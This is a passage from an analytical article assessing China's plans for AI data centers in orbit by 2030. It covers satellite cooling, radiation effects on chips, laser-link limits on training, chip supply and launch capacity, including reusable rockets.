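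Using fewer, larger satellites saves some mass because each satellite needs its own steering, radio and navigation equipment. But losing a one-megawatt satellite would remove 0.1% of a gigawatt fleet, ten times as much as losing a 100-kilowatt one. Turyshev prefers a fleet of smaller satellites and uses the megawatt satellite only to work out the physics. He cautions that neither size is ready to fly.

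### Three ways to arrange the hardware

Most developers, including ADA Space, plan separate solar wings and radiators, with a pumped liquid loop carrying heat from the computers to the radiators. This design lets engineers test each part separately and turn the radiators away from the Sun. The solar panels, batteries and radiators together weigh 29.4 kilograms per kilowatt of computing in Turyshev's base case, and the rest of the spacecraft brings the total to between 34 and 59 kilograms per kilowatt.

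Small meteoroids and debris are a particular problem for large radiators, because one hole can drain a coolant loop and the chance of avoiding any puncture falls exponentially with area. If a radiator of 25 square meters has a 99% chance of surviving its mission without a hole, one of 2,500 square meters has only a 37% chance. Designers therefore have to divide large radiators into sections that can be shut off separately, which adds valves, sensors and weight.

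Gaalema and colleagues propose building the radiator into each solar panel. Each panel is 1.7 meters square, with solar cells on the front, a one-kilowatt computer in the middle and a radiator on the back. Heat travels only about a meter, and the cooling uses no pumps. About 16,600 panels would form a sheet 20 meters wide and 2.2 kilometers long that supplies 16 megawatts, so 63 of these satellites would supply a gigawatt. If a panel fails, the satellite loses only a kilowatt. But the radiator emits heat from only one side and is as large as the solar array, while the radiators in the conventional designs they analyze are 27 to 41% of the array's area. Almost every component would also have to be custom-made.

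Bargatin and colleagues propose stringing thousands of small computers along a vertical tether. Gravity pulls slightly harder on the lower end, while the upper end tends to swing outward, so the chain stays taut without a rigid frame. Pressure from sunlight on the angled panels keeps them facing the Sun. Each link has two round solar panels three meters across, about two kilowatts of computing, and a water-cooled radiator measuring two meters by three. The electronics run at about 80°C. A chain a few kilometers long would supply 2 megawatts, and a chain a few tens of kilometers long would supply 20 megawatts.

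| Design | Power of one installation | Mass per kilowatt of computing |
|---|---|---|
| Separate wings and radiators (Turyshev) | 1 MW in the base case | 34–59 kg |
| Combined panels (Gaalema and colleagues) | 16 MW | about 9 kg |
| Tethered chain (Bargatin and colleagues) | 2–20 MW | about 5 kg, for the links alone |

Much of this gap comes from the assumptions. The tether's radiators would weigh 5 kilograms for 6 square meters, or about 0.8 kilograms per square meter. Turyshev uses 2 to 10 kilograms per square meter for radiators that can survive punctures, and even at 2, the radiator alone would weigh more than the whole 10-kilogram link. Gaalema and colleagues expect about 500 watts per kilogram from their solar layer, whereas Turyshev cites 30 to 165 from a survey of spacecraft. Both designs may become practical, but I wouldn't use their masses to judge a plan for 2030. A Chinese test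 satellite with a combined panel or a tether would suggest a serious effort to close the gap.

### The cooling test that began in October 2026

The most relevant Chinese experiment so far is the 10-kilowatt-class cooling system on ADA Space's October satellites, a liquid loop with very large fold-out radiators. According to Zhitong Finance, CAICT confirmed that the system works and found that it could keep a 10-kilowatt computer running continuously. By the law above, radiating 10 kilowatts at 50°C takes 18 square meters of emitting surface, or a two-sided panel of about 9 square meters. That is a large radiator for a small satellite, but a gigawatt would need 100,000 times the area.

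The published results don't include coolant temperatures, radiator area or measured heat load. The best indirect evidence is the 45-minute training run, in which the satellite adjusted all 32 billion parameters of its Qwen3 model within one orbit. At 10 kilowatts, a computer would release about 27 million joules in that time, enough to heat 200 kilograms of aluminum by roughly 150°C. If the computer drew that much power, the radiators must have removed most of the heat, but if it drew only 3 kilowatts, the body of the satellite could have absorbed much of it.

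A load near 10 kilowatts is plausible, because H100 chips with the same nominal speed would draw 6 to 11 kilowatts at full power, depending on how one counts their operations. But chips in a training run often work well below their nominal speed, so only a measurement can establish the actual load.

The run also lasted only about half an orbit, and the announcement gives no reason for stopping. A cooling system that can work continuously should be able to handle several orbits, especially in a dawn-dusk orbit. Jiemian compares the run with a limit of about 15 minutes for Google's prototype in orbit, but the comparison is little help in judging whose cooling is better unless both computers drew similar power.

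To succeed convincingly, the system would have to carry a measured load of about 10 kilowatts for several weeks, with steady coolant temperatures and chips at full speed. It should then last a year or more, because pumps wear out, coatings darken and absorb more sunlight, and the time in shadow changes with the seasons. Signs of failure would include short bursts of computing with long rests between them, falling clock speeds, a leak, or weaker computers on the next group of satellites. ACN Newswire describes the November figures as the first batch, so more should follow. A long silence would also be a bad sign, because ADA Space might not announce a failure.

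Even after a complete success, reaching 100 kilowatts would be a large step. If the coolant is water that warms by 10 degrees as it passes the chips, a 10-kilowatt loop has to pump about a quarter of a kilogram a second, and a 100-kilowatt loop needs ten times as much. The radiator also has to be ten times larger, with more joints to unfold and more area for debris to hit.

Other Chinese teams are working on parts of this problem. Huang, Wang and colleagues built a radiator for high-power spacecraft and tested it on the ground, using infrared heaters to imitate the changing heat it would absorb in orbit (*Infrared cage thermal balance test of high-power spacecraft heat pipe radiator*, 2026). The radiator's heat pipes move heat by evaporating and condensing a fluid. Because each pipe is sealed, a puncture in one need not drain the others.

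The China Academy of Space Technology, part of CASC, has led a test of liquid-metal cooling on China's space station. Equipment built by a Chinese Academy of Sciences institute melted a bismuth alloy and circulated it in weightlessness, Huanqiu reports. Liquid metal can quickly draw heat from a small, hot component, so CASC may find it useful for dense computers, but it does not reduce the size of the radiator.

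### Lu Jianhua's warning

Lu Jianhua, a Tsinghua professor who directs a national laboratory for space networks, said in April that the heat problem needs a proper feasibility study first, and that people should not rush to launch satellites until someone solves it. Lu wants China to develop space computing, but said in July that how to do it was still being explored.

In the same article, Yang Jie quotes Liu Yaoqi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Computing Technology, who gives the engineers' side of the argument. Liu wasn't answering Lu directly, but also said that cooling is hard. It involves a chain of problems, Liu said, including getting heat out of the chip, choosing soft or hard thermal pads, designing the fine channels in the cooling plates and making pumps reliable, all of which need extensive testing.

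Engineers can do much of that testing in a vacuum chamber, as Huang and colleagues did. But they have to launch a satellite to test the effects of years of weightlessness, in which gas bubbles no longer rise out of the coolant and can collect in a pump. ADA Space's test is therefore a reasonable exception to Lu's rule, since launching one 10-kilowatt satellite risks little and engineers can learn things from it that they can't learn from a study.

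Lu's warning applies much more strongly to whole constellations. A design fault in a cooling loop would affect every satellite already built with it, and the satellites would be hard to repair in orbit. ADA Space wants about 1,000 satellites in service before 2030, so it will have to settle on a design soon. But it should first run its cooling system at full load for at least a year, which means waiting until late 2027 at the earliest.

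## Chips, laser links and running AI across many satellites

Chips in orbit must survive radiation as well as stay cool, and the largest AI jobs need many chips that constantly exchange data. Ordinary data-center chips seem to tolerate the radiation in low orbit fairly well. The slow links between satellites are a much bigger obstacle, though mainly for training.

### What radiation does to chips

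Fast protons and heavier particles constantly pass through a satellite in low Earth orbit. They leave electric charge behind, and some of it stays trapped in a chip's insulating layers. Over the years the transistors leak more current and eventually stop switching properly. Engineers call the cumulative exposure the total dose and measure it in rads. (One rad is a hundredth of a joule of absorbed energy per kilogram.)

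Other damage is sudden. A single particle can flip a stored bit from 0 to 1. Most flipped bits in an AI model make no noticeable difference, but one in the wrong place can crash the program or silently corrupt a result. More rarely, a particle causes a short circuit that burns out the chip unless the satellite cuts the power immediately.

Zhang Yalin, the founder of the Chinese AI chipmaker Enflame, told a roundtable covered by Zhang Yushuo that radiation in orbit can be tens to hundreds of times higher than on the ground. He added that the most advanced chips tend to be more vulnerable. Their smaller transistors hold each bit with less charge, so a weaker radiation strike can flip it.

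Radiation-hardened chips are designed to resist all this, but they are expensive and slow. NASA's Perseverance rover on Mars has a hardened processor that runs at up to 200 megahertz, less than a tenth of the clock speed of a laptop processor. Van Berkel (2026), in *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute*, notes that Starlink satellites use some hardened parts, but rules such parts out for affordable AI computing. Hardened parts make more sense in a small controller that watches the AI chips and cuts their power after a short circuit.

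The cheaper choice is to fly ordinary chips behind a metal shield, with memory that stores extra check bits and uses them to repair most flipped bits. The shield can be light compared with the satellite. Ten millimeters of aluminum weighs 27 kilograms per square meter, so a one-meter box around a 100-kilowatt computer would weigh about 160 kilograms, or 1.6 kilograms per kilowatt, while Turyshev's whole satellite weighs 34 to 59 kilograms per kilowatt. But a shield mainly reduces the total radiation dose, and the fastest particles still pass through it.

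Flight computers often handle the remaining errors by running each calculation on three units and taking the majority answer. Doing this for AI would cut the useful work from each gigawatt to a third. Saving progress regularly, repeating any work that fails, and carrying a few spare chips needs much less extra computing power.

### Evidence from beams and flights

Google fired 67-megaelectronvolt protons at one of its AI chips (TPUs) to imitate the radiation in its chosen orbit. Van Berkel writes that a chip there, behind 10 millimeters of aluminum, would receive about 150 rads a year, or 750 over a five-year life. According to Google's design paper, memory was the weakest part, and it began to malfunction only at about 2,000 rads. That margin is comfortable at Google's orbit of 650 kilometers, but the city of Beijing has chosen 700 to 800 kilometers, where the radiation is stronger.

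The risk from sudden errors is less settled. Google's researchers thought the rate was probably acceptable for inference but wanted more study of training. If an error spoils one answer, the user can ask again, but in training thousands of chips work in step, and one crash can stop them all. If each chip had one serious error a year, a job on 100,000 chips would be interrupted about every five minutes.

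Starcloud launched an NVIDIA H100 in November 2025. The chip ran Gemma, a small Google model, and trained an even smaller one on the works of Shakespeare. The flight showed that a data-center chip can work in orbit, but one chip is too small a sample to establish a failure rate.

Google's first satellite, which is about the size of a refrigerator and carries four TPUs, reached orbit around the start of October 2026. It answered its first query in the last week of that month, according to *We’ve received our first response from the Project Suncatcher prototype satellite* (Beals, 2026). A year of error counts would be far more useful than a first answer, but Google can't have them before October 2027.

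Jewett (2026) reports in *Nvidia Debuts Computing Platform for Space, Working With SpaceX* that NVIDIA has worked with SpaceX to redesign its Vera Rubin computing platform for space. SpaceX will therefore have a supplier that adapts its best product to orbit, while CASC has no access to NVIDIA.

### Chips that China could fly in quantity

The United States has restricted sales of leading AI chips to China since 2022. It has loosened and tightened the rules several times, but CASC faces particularly high barriers. In August 2022, the US put two CASC institutes that make space electronics on its trade blacklist, and its policy is to refuse licenses to export radiation-hardened space chips to China. A private Chinese company could perhaps fly a few NVIDIA chips that it already owns, but a gigawatt-scale project could not rely on that supply.

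The chips would have to be Chinese, and Chinese chips have a short flight record. *The Intelligent Machine Center has developed a space-based large-scale model* (Institute of Computing Technology, Chinese Academy of Sciences, 2025) describes an onboard computer with Chinese core components and a fault-tolerant design. The computer had run for more than 100 days by May 2025. It runs at about 100 TOPS, one-fortieth of an H100's peak, and the engineers had to shrink their model from 1.02 billion parameters to 0.23 billion to fit it.

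The MetaX graphics chip that joined the Three-Body constellation in July 2026 is a more relevant test, because MetaX designs chips for data centers. Fei Yuejian of Yunjian, one of the satellite's developers, said the mission was to send a Chinese high-performance chip into space and verify that it works reliably there, Zhejiang Online reported. The story appeared less than 12 hours after liftoff, when the developers could have known, at most, that the chip had switched on.

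Libra, ADA Space's most powerful satellite, has far more computing power than either, but the company did not say which chips it uses when it announced the test results, though Chinese companies usually advertise domestic chips. If Libra does use domestic chips, it is the best evidence so far that China can build a powerful orbital computer without American parts.

The Beijing Space Computing Innovation Center also plans to develop chips for space, according to the Beijing Municipal Government. A new chip typically takes two or three years to go from design to production, so these could reach orbit in large numbers only near the end of CASC's five-year period. Until then, satellite builders will have to use chips designed for the ground.

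Whether China can supply enough chips depends on the size of the fleet. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its leading chip, the Ascend 910C, in 2026. Huawei sells the chips in systems of 384, which the research firm SemiAnalysis estimates draw about 560 kilowatts each. At that rate, 1,000 satellites with 10 kilowatts of computing each would use about 7,000 chips, a little over 1% of Huawei's planned output. A fleet with a gigawatt of computing would use nearly 700,000, more than the whole year's planned output, and operators of data centers on the ground in China want the same chips.

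China's chip shortage therefore wouldn't excuse delays to the constellations it has already announced, but it would seriously constrain a gigawatt system. SemiAnalysis also estimates that Huawei's system needs more than twice as much power as NVIDIA's for the same work, so a gigawatt of Ascend chips would do less than half as much. CASC could still meet its target with these less efficient chips, because it promised an amount of power. Huawei's chips do have one small advantage, which is that their transistors are larger than those in NVIDIA's newest chips, and this may make them somewhat less sensitive to radiation.

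### Why inference spreads easily

A fleet can split inference by sending each question to a different satellite. The satellites don't need to exchange data during inference, as long as each one can hold the whole model. At one byte per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters takes about a terabyte of memory, which requires at least 13 H100s. A 100-kilowatt satellite could carry many more.

Van Berkel calculates that a few racks could run several copies of such a model for many users at once. He treats one 100-kilowatt satellite as roughly equal to one rack on the ground, and expects more efficient chips will soon let a single satellite do the same work. On that basis, satellites would run inference about as fast as racks on the ground. The speed of a laser link hardly matters, because the heavy data traffic stays inside the satellite.

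Training is different because all the chips are improving the same model. In the usual method, each satellite would hold a full copy of the model and process its own share of the text. It would then calculate a gradient, a list of the small changes to each parameter that would reduce the model's error. The satellites would have to average their gradients before the next step to keep their copies identical. A training run repeats this process many thousands of times.

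### What a laser link does to a training step

The time for one step is roughly the time to compute plus the time to exchange gradients:

t = 6ND / F + G / B

N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens each satellite processes per step. Each token takes about six operations per parameter. F is the number of useful operations per second, G is the size of the gradient in bytes, and B is the speed of the link in bytes per second.

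Suppose two satellites train a model with 32 billion parameters. Each processes 500,000 tokens per step, which takes 96 quadrillion operations. The satellites then exchange gradients, which are 64 gigabytes each at two bytes per parameter. A 100-gigabit laser link carries 12.5 gigabytes a second, so the exchange takes about 5 seconds. In van Berkel's model of a ground data center, each rack has 72 links of 100 gigabytes a second, and the same exchange takes about 9 milliseconds.

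| Pair of machines | Computing | Exchange | One step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two racks on the ground | 0.38 s | 0.01 s | 0.39 s |
| Two 100 kW satellites, one laser link | 0.38 s | 5.1 s | 5.5 s |
| Two satellites like Libra, one laser link | 6.0 s | 5.1 s | 11.1 s |

These figures assume that the chips reach half their nominal speed, which is typical of well-run training on the ground. Satellites like Libra lose a little under half their time to the link, while the 100-kilowatt satellites lose more than 90%. The laser becomes a worse bottleneck as the computers improve, so a good result with small satellites wouldn't show that the method works for large ones.

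Van Berkel works out the same problem for about a gigawatt, with 8,000 satellites training a trillion-parameter model. He arranges the satellites in a cube, each linked by laser to six neighbors. Data can pass from one half of the fleet to the other at about 10 terabytes a second, compared with 28,800 on the ground. In his example, each training step needs 3 milliseconds of computing and moves 12 terabytes between the halves, which takes 0.4 milliseconds on the ground and 1.2 seconds in orbit. Training in orbit would be roughly 400 times slower, or almost 1,800 times slower if the satellites formed a flat grid with four links each.

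The gap is real, but two of van Berkel's assumptions make it look larger than it has to be. He uses a million tokens per step, while Meta used up to 16 million for Llama 3 in 2024. At that size, the satellites would compute for 48 milliseconds between exchanges, and the slowdown would be about 25-fold. Google DeepMind also published an alternative to averaging after every step in 2023, though van Berkel sees no obvious one. In this method, called DiLoCo, groups of chips train separately for around 500 steps before they share results. The two 100-kilowatt satellites in the table would then compute for more than three minutes between exchanges, and the exchanges would take up less than 3% of their time. However, published tests of such methods have used models much smaller than the leading ones.

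Faster lasers would also help. Google proposes links of up to 10 terabits a second, a hundred times faster than Starlink's, for a cluster of 81 satellites within a radius of about a kilometer. Neighboring satellites have to fly just a few hundred meters apart because a laser beam spreads with distance. Van Berkel points out that keeping thousands of satellites in formation would be difficult, because up to 48,000 beams would have to stay on target and debris from one collision could destroy others nearby. Google plans to launch two satellites in 2027 to test fast laser links, according to 快科技's *4枚TPU芯片上天！谷歌太空AI首秀* (2026).

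Van Berkel concludes that affordable training of the largest models in orbit isn't credible within two or three years, and that even ten years looks optimistic. That timeline seems right for the largest models but too pessimistic for smaller ones that fit on one or a few satellites.

### ADA Space's training satellites

ADA Space's plan fits this division of labor quite well. Each of its 400 training satellites would have about 60 times the computing power of one of its 2,400 inference satellites. Running at half its nominal 2,500 POPS, a single training satellite could train a model like Qwen3-32B from scratch in about two months, using the roughly 36 trillion tokens that Qwen3's developers used. Big satellites are therefore a sensible way to avoid the laser problem for medium-sized models, if anyone can supply each one with the 440 kilowatts or more its chips would need.

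Training one model across all 400 satellites would be much harder. Ma reports that the constellation would use laser links and fly at 500 to 1,000 kilometers, in both sun-synchronous and low-inclination orbits. If the 400 training satellites were spread evenly around a single orbit, they would be about 110 kilometers apart, hundreds of times the spacing in Google's design. A Chinese test of satellites in tight formation would suggest that somebody intends to train a model across many of them.

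ADA Space launched the October satellites partly to test training in orbit and high-speed lasers, Deng reported on the day of the launch. The first results cover training but not the lasers. During Libra's 45-minute run, the model's error fell steadily. That run probably used Qwen3-32B, but the company's announcement, carried by ACN Newswire, doesn't confirm this because it lists the training of Qwen3-32B as a separate item.

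Jiemian writes that earlier AI tests in space were mostly limited to inference and light adjustment of trained models. Updating every parameter of a 32-billion-parameter model is an advance on that. At van Berkel's figure of 12 bytes per parameter, the satellite needs about 384 gigabytes of memory for the weights, gradients and related numbers, so it must carry something like a full AI server.

Still, the run lasted only 45 minutes, in which Libra could have processed about 230 million tokens at half its nominal speed. Training the whole model from scratch at that pace would take nearly 14 years, and a satellite in low orbit lasts about five years. Exceeding the 15-minute limit on Google's satellite also doesn't show much about training, because Google's chips were answering simple queries with a finished model, according to NPR's *Google launches Project Suncatcher, a step towards AI data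 centers in space* (2026).

The most useful missing number is tokens per second. With it, anyone could calculate the share of the hardware's nominal speed that went into training:

utilization = 6 × parameters × tokens per second / nominal speed

Well-run data centers use 40 to 70% of their chips' capacity. At 40%, Libra would process about 67,000 tokens a second when training a 32-billion-parameter model. Sustaining close to that rate for several days would show that a satellite can do serious training. A few thousand tokens a second would mean that the chips were mostly idle.

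The test would also cover the links if the model were too big for one satellite. Training a 70-billion-parameter model at 12 bytes per parameter takes 840 gigabytes of memory, more than the 640 gigabytes on a server with eight H100s. If two satellites trained it together at more than about 80% of the speed of two servers on the ground, that would be strong evidence that training across a fleet can work. ADA Space's tests so far have used only one satellite for training.

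### Links to the ground

The satellites also have to receive jobs from Earth and send back the results, which takes little data for text. An efficient chip uses about 0.2 joules per token, so a gigawatt could produce almost five billion tokens a second. At four bytes per token, that is about 150 gigabits a second for the whole fleet. Even if questions were ten times as long as the answers, the total would stay under two terabits a second. Photographs or video sent up for a quick check would need far more data for the same energy.

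The distance adds little delay. A signal takes a few thousandths of a second to reach a satellite overhead, and under a tenth of a second to be relayed by other satellites from the far side of the Earth. Without a relay, the user may have to wait until the satellite next passes over a ground station.

Reliability is harder to achieve. Turyshev stresses that weather, visibility, scheduling and pointing errors bring the average speed of a ground link well below its peak. Clouds are the main problem for lasers. If four ground stations were each cloudy half the time, and their weather were unrelated, all four would be blocked about 6% of the time, or 23 days a year, which is more downtime than cloud-computing customers would accept. Stations in one country also tend to share weather. The Tiansuan constellation has added stations in Beijing and Hefei to its earlier ones in eastern and southern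 China. SpaceX plans to get around the problem by sending results through Starlink's radio links, and China's national internet constellation could eventually do the same.

New software also has to travel over these links. The Institute of Computing Technology needed 12 interrupted sessions to upload its 0.23-billion-parameter model, using software that handles files of up to 1,024 megabytes. At the same pace, a 32-billion-parameter model would take more than 300 sessions. An orbital data center needs much faster uplinks to keep its models current.

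### Computers that nobody can repair

On the ground, technicians replace broken parts every day. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, unexpected faults stopped the job 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. Graphics chips and their memory caused 220 of those stops, a rate of about 9 faults per 100 chips a year, though a restart fixed some of these faults.

Turyshev assumes that no crew will visit an orbital data center, so operators can only monitor its health, change its software, route work around broken parts and launch replacements. If 5% of the chips failed permanently each year, 77% would still work after five years, and the fleet would deliver about 12% less computing over its life than if no chips had failed. This loss is manageable if a failed chip doesn't disable the rest of the satellite. A broken pump or power converter is worse because it can disable hundreds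 of working chips.

Chips that still work also become outdated. Epoch AI estimates that leading AI chips do about 40% more work per watt each year, so a five-year-old chip does less than a fifth as much as a new one with the same power. A data center on the ground can replace its servers and keep the building, grid connection and cooling. A satellite's solar panels and radiators burn up with its chips when it re-enters the atmosphere. But because sunlight is free, an old satellite can keep doing simpler jobs until it fails, while an old server on the ground may no longer be worth its electricity bill.

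If each satellite lasted five years, a one-gigawatt fleet of 100-kilowatt satellites would need about 2,000 replacements a year. Based on Turyshev's figures for satellite mass, 7,000 to 12,000 tons of old satellites would burn up in the atmosphere each year. Van Berkel cites a simulation of 10,000 tons a year by the US agency NOAA, in which the resulting aluminum oxide dust changed temperatures in the upper atmosphere by about 1.5°C.

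Aging also affects when CASC should launch its satellites. Chinese chips already trail the best American ones, and satellites launched in 2027 would have used up most of their five-year lives by the end of 2030. CASC would do better to launch small test batches early and wait to equip most of the fleet with the newest chips it can get. But that would leave most of the launches to the last two years of the plan.

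## Launching the satellites and finding room for them

Even on the most optimistic estimate, a gigawatt of computing satellites would weigh 10,000 tons. China put 338 tons of spacecraft into orbit in 2025, according to figures from the astronomer Jonathan McDowell in Aviation Week's *Global Orbital Launch Rate Jumped 25% In 2025* (2026). If CASC leaves most of its launches until 2029 and 2030 to get better chips, it will depend on rockets that China is only starting to fly.

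### What a gigawatt weighs

The estimate of 10,000 tons for a gigawatt comes from Elon Musk, who assumed in October 2025 that each ton of satellite could supply 100 kilowatts of computing, van Berkel writes. No satellite has come close to that, and even SpaceX's AI1 design would need around 14,000 tons of satellites to supply a gigawatt.

Satellites already in orbit suggest a much higher figure. Van Berkel estimates that a Starlink V2 Mini weighs 800 kilograms and has 100 square meters of solar panels, which produce 400 watts per square meter. At that output, a gigawatt of these satellites would weigh 20,000 tons. But 400 watts per square meter requires cells that are 30% efficient, and Starlink uses cheaper silicon. Gaalema and colleagues estimate 239 watts per square meter for the next Starlink model, which would raise the weight to about 33,000 tons. The comparison is rough because a Starlink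 satellite carries large antennas instead of AI servers and their radiators.

Turyshev's design study gives 34 to 59 kilograms per kilowatt, or 34,000 to 59,000 tons for a gigawatt. The low end of that range nearly matches the Starlink estimate, so 34,000 tons is a reasonable central figure.

### How many launches that takes

Science and Technology Daily reports that the Long March 12 can lift at least 6 tons to a sun-synchronous orbit at 700 kilometers. That is almost exactly the orbit the city of Beijing has chosen. The newer Long March 10B can lift 16 tons to low orbit when CASC recovers its first stage. It would carry less to a dawn-dusk orbit, which is higher and where the rocket gets no help from the Earth's rotation, so the launch counts below for this rocket are minimums.

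| Mass of a gigawatt | Basis | Long March 12 launches | Long March 10B launches | Years at China's 2025 tonnage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 tons | Musk's assumption | 1,667 | 625 | 30 |
| 34,000 tons | Turyshev's low figure, close to Starlink | 5,667 | 2,125 | 101 |
| 59,000 tons | Turyshev's high figure | 9,833 | 3,688 | 175 |

China made 93 launches in 2025 by the official count, and BryceTech's *Global Orbital Space Launches* gives the same number. McDowell counts 92. At that rate, 2,125 launches would take 23 years, even if China launched nothing else.

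The real number of launches would be higher still, because a rocket can carry only whole satellites. A 100-kilowatt satellite weighs 3.4 to 5.9 tons by Turyshev's figures, so a Long March 12 could carry only one, and 10,000 satellites would take 10,000 launches. A Long March 10B could carry two to four.

China's launch rate is rising, but not nearly fast enough. China made 44 launches in the first half of 2026, according to ChinaTechNews' *China Prepares Massive Rocket Launch Surge as Commercial Space Sector Accelerates* (2026), and 70 by the end of September, according to the same site's *Commercial Space Sector in China Hits Record Launch Cadence* (2026). The site attributes all 70 to the commercial sector, but that number and the 19% growth it reports fit only the total for all Chinese launches. That pace suggests between 95 and 110 launches for the year.

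The mass China launches isn't rising with its number of launches. It had launched about 215 tons by around September, a pace no faster than in 2025, according to Jonathan's Space Pages' *Satellite statistics*. The site also shows that four Chinese launches had failed by then, out of six failures worldwide.

CASC would have to launch 34,000 tons in four years, or 8,500 a year, to finish by the end of 2030. The world launched around 3,300 tons in 2025 by McDowell's figures, and 2,921 of those were American. Even Musk's figure of 10,000 tons would require 2,500 a year, so China would have to launch close to the American total and use all of that mass for computing. Completing a gigawatt by 2030 therefore seems out of reach based on launch capacity alone.

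One megawatt, split across ten satellites of 100 kilowatts each, would take only about ten Long March 12 launches, or as few as three with the Long March 10B. CASC could use rockets that already fly to launch enough satellites for the middle reading of its promise.

Bigger rockets would help, but probably not in time. The full Long March 10 is meant to lift 70 tons to low orbit, so it could launch 34,000 tons in about 490 flights. But China is building it to land astronauts on the Moon and has not yet sent one to orbit. The 15th Five-Year Plan also calls for a reusable heavy-lift rocket, which China in Space's *Reusable Rockets, Deep Space Exploration, Connectivity Constellations Discussed at 2026's Two Sessions* (2026) identifies as the Long March 9. Its designers have aimed for a first flight in the early 2030s.

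The Plan commits the state much more clearly to rockets than to data centers. It calls for breakthroughs in reusable launchers and for mass production of rockets and spacecraft. The line closest to space computing describes a service system combining "communication, navigation, sensing, and computing" (China in Space's translation).

### Why reusable rockets matter

Most of a rocket's cost is in its first stage, or booster, which powers the first few minutes of flight and then usually falls into the sea or onto land. LandSpace, a private company in Beijing, says the booster accounts for about 70% of the cost of building its Zhuque-3 rocket, while fuel is only 1 to 3% of the cost of a launch, as Chu (2026) reports in *All 9 recovered engines from China's Zhuque-3 reusable rocket pass acceptance tests*. If LandSpace can reuse a booster, it has to build only the parts that make up the other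 30% or so of the building cost for each new launch.

But a returning booster has to save fuel for landing, so the rocket carries less. The cost per kilogram, compared with throwing the booster away, is roughly

c = (0.7 / n + 0.3) / m

Here n is the number of times each booster flies, and m is the share of the payload that the rocket keeps when it recovers the booster. The Long March 12B can lift about 20 tons to low orbit if CASC discards the booster and 12 tons if CASC recovers it, so m is 0.6. With those numbers, flying each booster twice would cost 8% more per kilogram than discarding it after one flight. Three flights would save 11%, and ten would save 38%. Repairs and recovery ships would reduce the savings. A first successful landing therefore won't save money unless boosters go on to fly several times.

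For a gigawatt, reusing boosters matters even more for production than for price. The Long March 10B's booster has seven engines, so 2,125 launches with new boosters would take almost 15,000 engines. If each booster flew ten times, about 213 boosters and 1,500 engines would be enough. None of China's new rockets recovers its upper stage, so factories would still have to build 2,125 upper stages, or about ten a week for four years. SpaceX designed Starship to reuse both stages, partly to avoid this problem.

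### What China has recovered so far

In January 2026, a Reuters story carried by The Star called the lack of a reusable rocket China's key bottleneck. CASC recovered its first booster on July 10, when the Long March 10B flew for the first time from the commercial launch site in Hainan. A ship caught the booster in a net at sea about six minutes after it separated from the upper stage, according to Science and Technology Daily. Only SpaceX and Blue Origin had recovered an orbital booster before, Billings (2026) notes in *China's long march to reusable rocketry hits another milestone*.

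The net lets the booster fly without landing legs, so the rocket can carry more payload. The ship has a 67-meter tower strung with cables, which move to meet the booster as it descends, and can hold its position to within half a meter in waves of three to four meters, CCTV reports. The business site Huxiu points out that this moves some of the cost from the rocket to operations at sea, because the ship also needs tugs, escorts and a port.

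CASC planned to fly the same booster again by the end of 2026. Lou Luliang, the rocket's chief designer, gave CCTV a looser schedule of a few months to half a year, and said CASC had designed the booster for ten flights. The booster does not appear to have flown again by early December.

LandSpace followed on August 19, when Zhuque-3's booster landed on its legs in Gansu, the first Chinese recovery on land, according to Guangming Online's *China launches Zhuque-3, achieving its first rocket recovery on land* (2026). By November 20, workers had taken each engine apart to see how it had aged, and all nine had passed ground tests, one of which lasted about 185 seconds. This work took three months, and the booster has not flown again. SpaceX has taken nine days to prepare a Falcon 9 booster for another flight.

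| Rocket | Builder | First flight | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long March 10B | CASC | July 2026 | Booster recovered on the first flight, reflight planned by the end of 2026 |
| Zhuque-3 | LandSpace | December 2025 | Booster lost on the first flight and recovered on the second, engines cleared to fly again |
| Long March 12A | CASC | December 2025 | Booster lost on the first flight, second flight in preparation in August |
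| Long March 12B | CASC | June 2026 | No landing attempted on the first flight |
| Long March 12 | CASC | November 2024 | In regular service, not reusable |

The Long March 12A's booster failed during its final landing burn, according to China Economic Net. Space Daily's *In June 2026, China rolled its brand-new Long March 12B* (2026) reports that the Long March 12B carried paying customers' satellites on its first flight. That was an odd risk to take with a new rocket, and it suggests the customers badly needed a launch. Tianlong-3, a private rocket, failed on its first flight in April.

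China Economic Net argues that China's progress has been fast, since SpaceX needed more than four years and over ten attempts to land a booster, while CASC managed it on a first flight. The comparison is fair for landing, but SpaceX took much longer to build up a high launch rate. It landed its first Falcon 9 booster in December 2015, reused one in March 2017, and first flew the rocket more than a hundred times in a year in 2024. If China takes as long, it will reach that rate around 2035. It may well be faster, because the method has been shown to work and several Chinese teams are trying it, but even in half the time it would not reach that rate until the end of 2030.

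The bottleneck that Reuters described has changed but remains. China can now recover a booster, but it has yet to show that it can fly one again, cheaply and often. The most useful sign of progress in the next few months would be a second flight of the Long March 10B booster, followed by the same booster flying five or more times in a year.

### The queue for Chinese rockets

China is also building two internet constellations. The state-owned Guowang network had about 137 of its planned 13,000 satellites in January 2026, according to Behind the Black's *China launches twice from today different spaceports* (2026). That estimate covers 18 launch groups, and the 29th went up on November 9. At about nine satellites per group, the 11 later groups would bring Guowang to around 235.

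Behind the Black's *Two overnight launches from SpaceX and China* (2026) estimates that Qianfan, a constellation backed by Shanghai, had about 155 satellites in May. It needs 648 for its first phase and hoped to have them all by the end of the year. China in Space reported that Zhang Qi, one of Qianfan's managers, called in March for cheaper and more frequent launches and admitted that routine flights of reusable rockets were still some time away. Zhang also wanted a mechanism for adjusting launch schedules so that Qianfan could be sure of getting its satellites up.

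These networks have priority over orbital data centers in practice, because the Five-Year Plan names satellite internet and their operators already have factories producing satellites. Smaller customers use whatever rockets are available. ADA Space's eight October satellites flew on LandSpace's older, expendable Zhuque-2E, which had last launched 29 days earlier, Deng reports. CASC has better access to rockets than ADA Space because it builds most of them, but it also has to launch for Guowang, the space station, the military and the Moon program.

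So far, CASC has not announced that it has reserved large blocks of Long March 10B launches for computing satellites. Doing so would be strong evidence that it intends to build a gigawatt of data centers in orbit.

### How a country files for frequencies and orbits

Satellites need radio frequencies, and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, keeps the world register of who uses which. A company has to apply through its government, which files the frequencies, the orbits and the number of satellites, and the ITU publishes the details. The filing date matters because whoever files later generally has to negotiate with earlier filers to avoid interfering with their systems.

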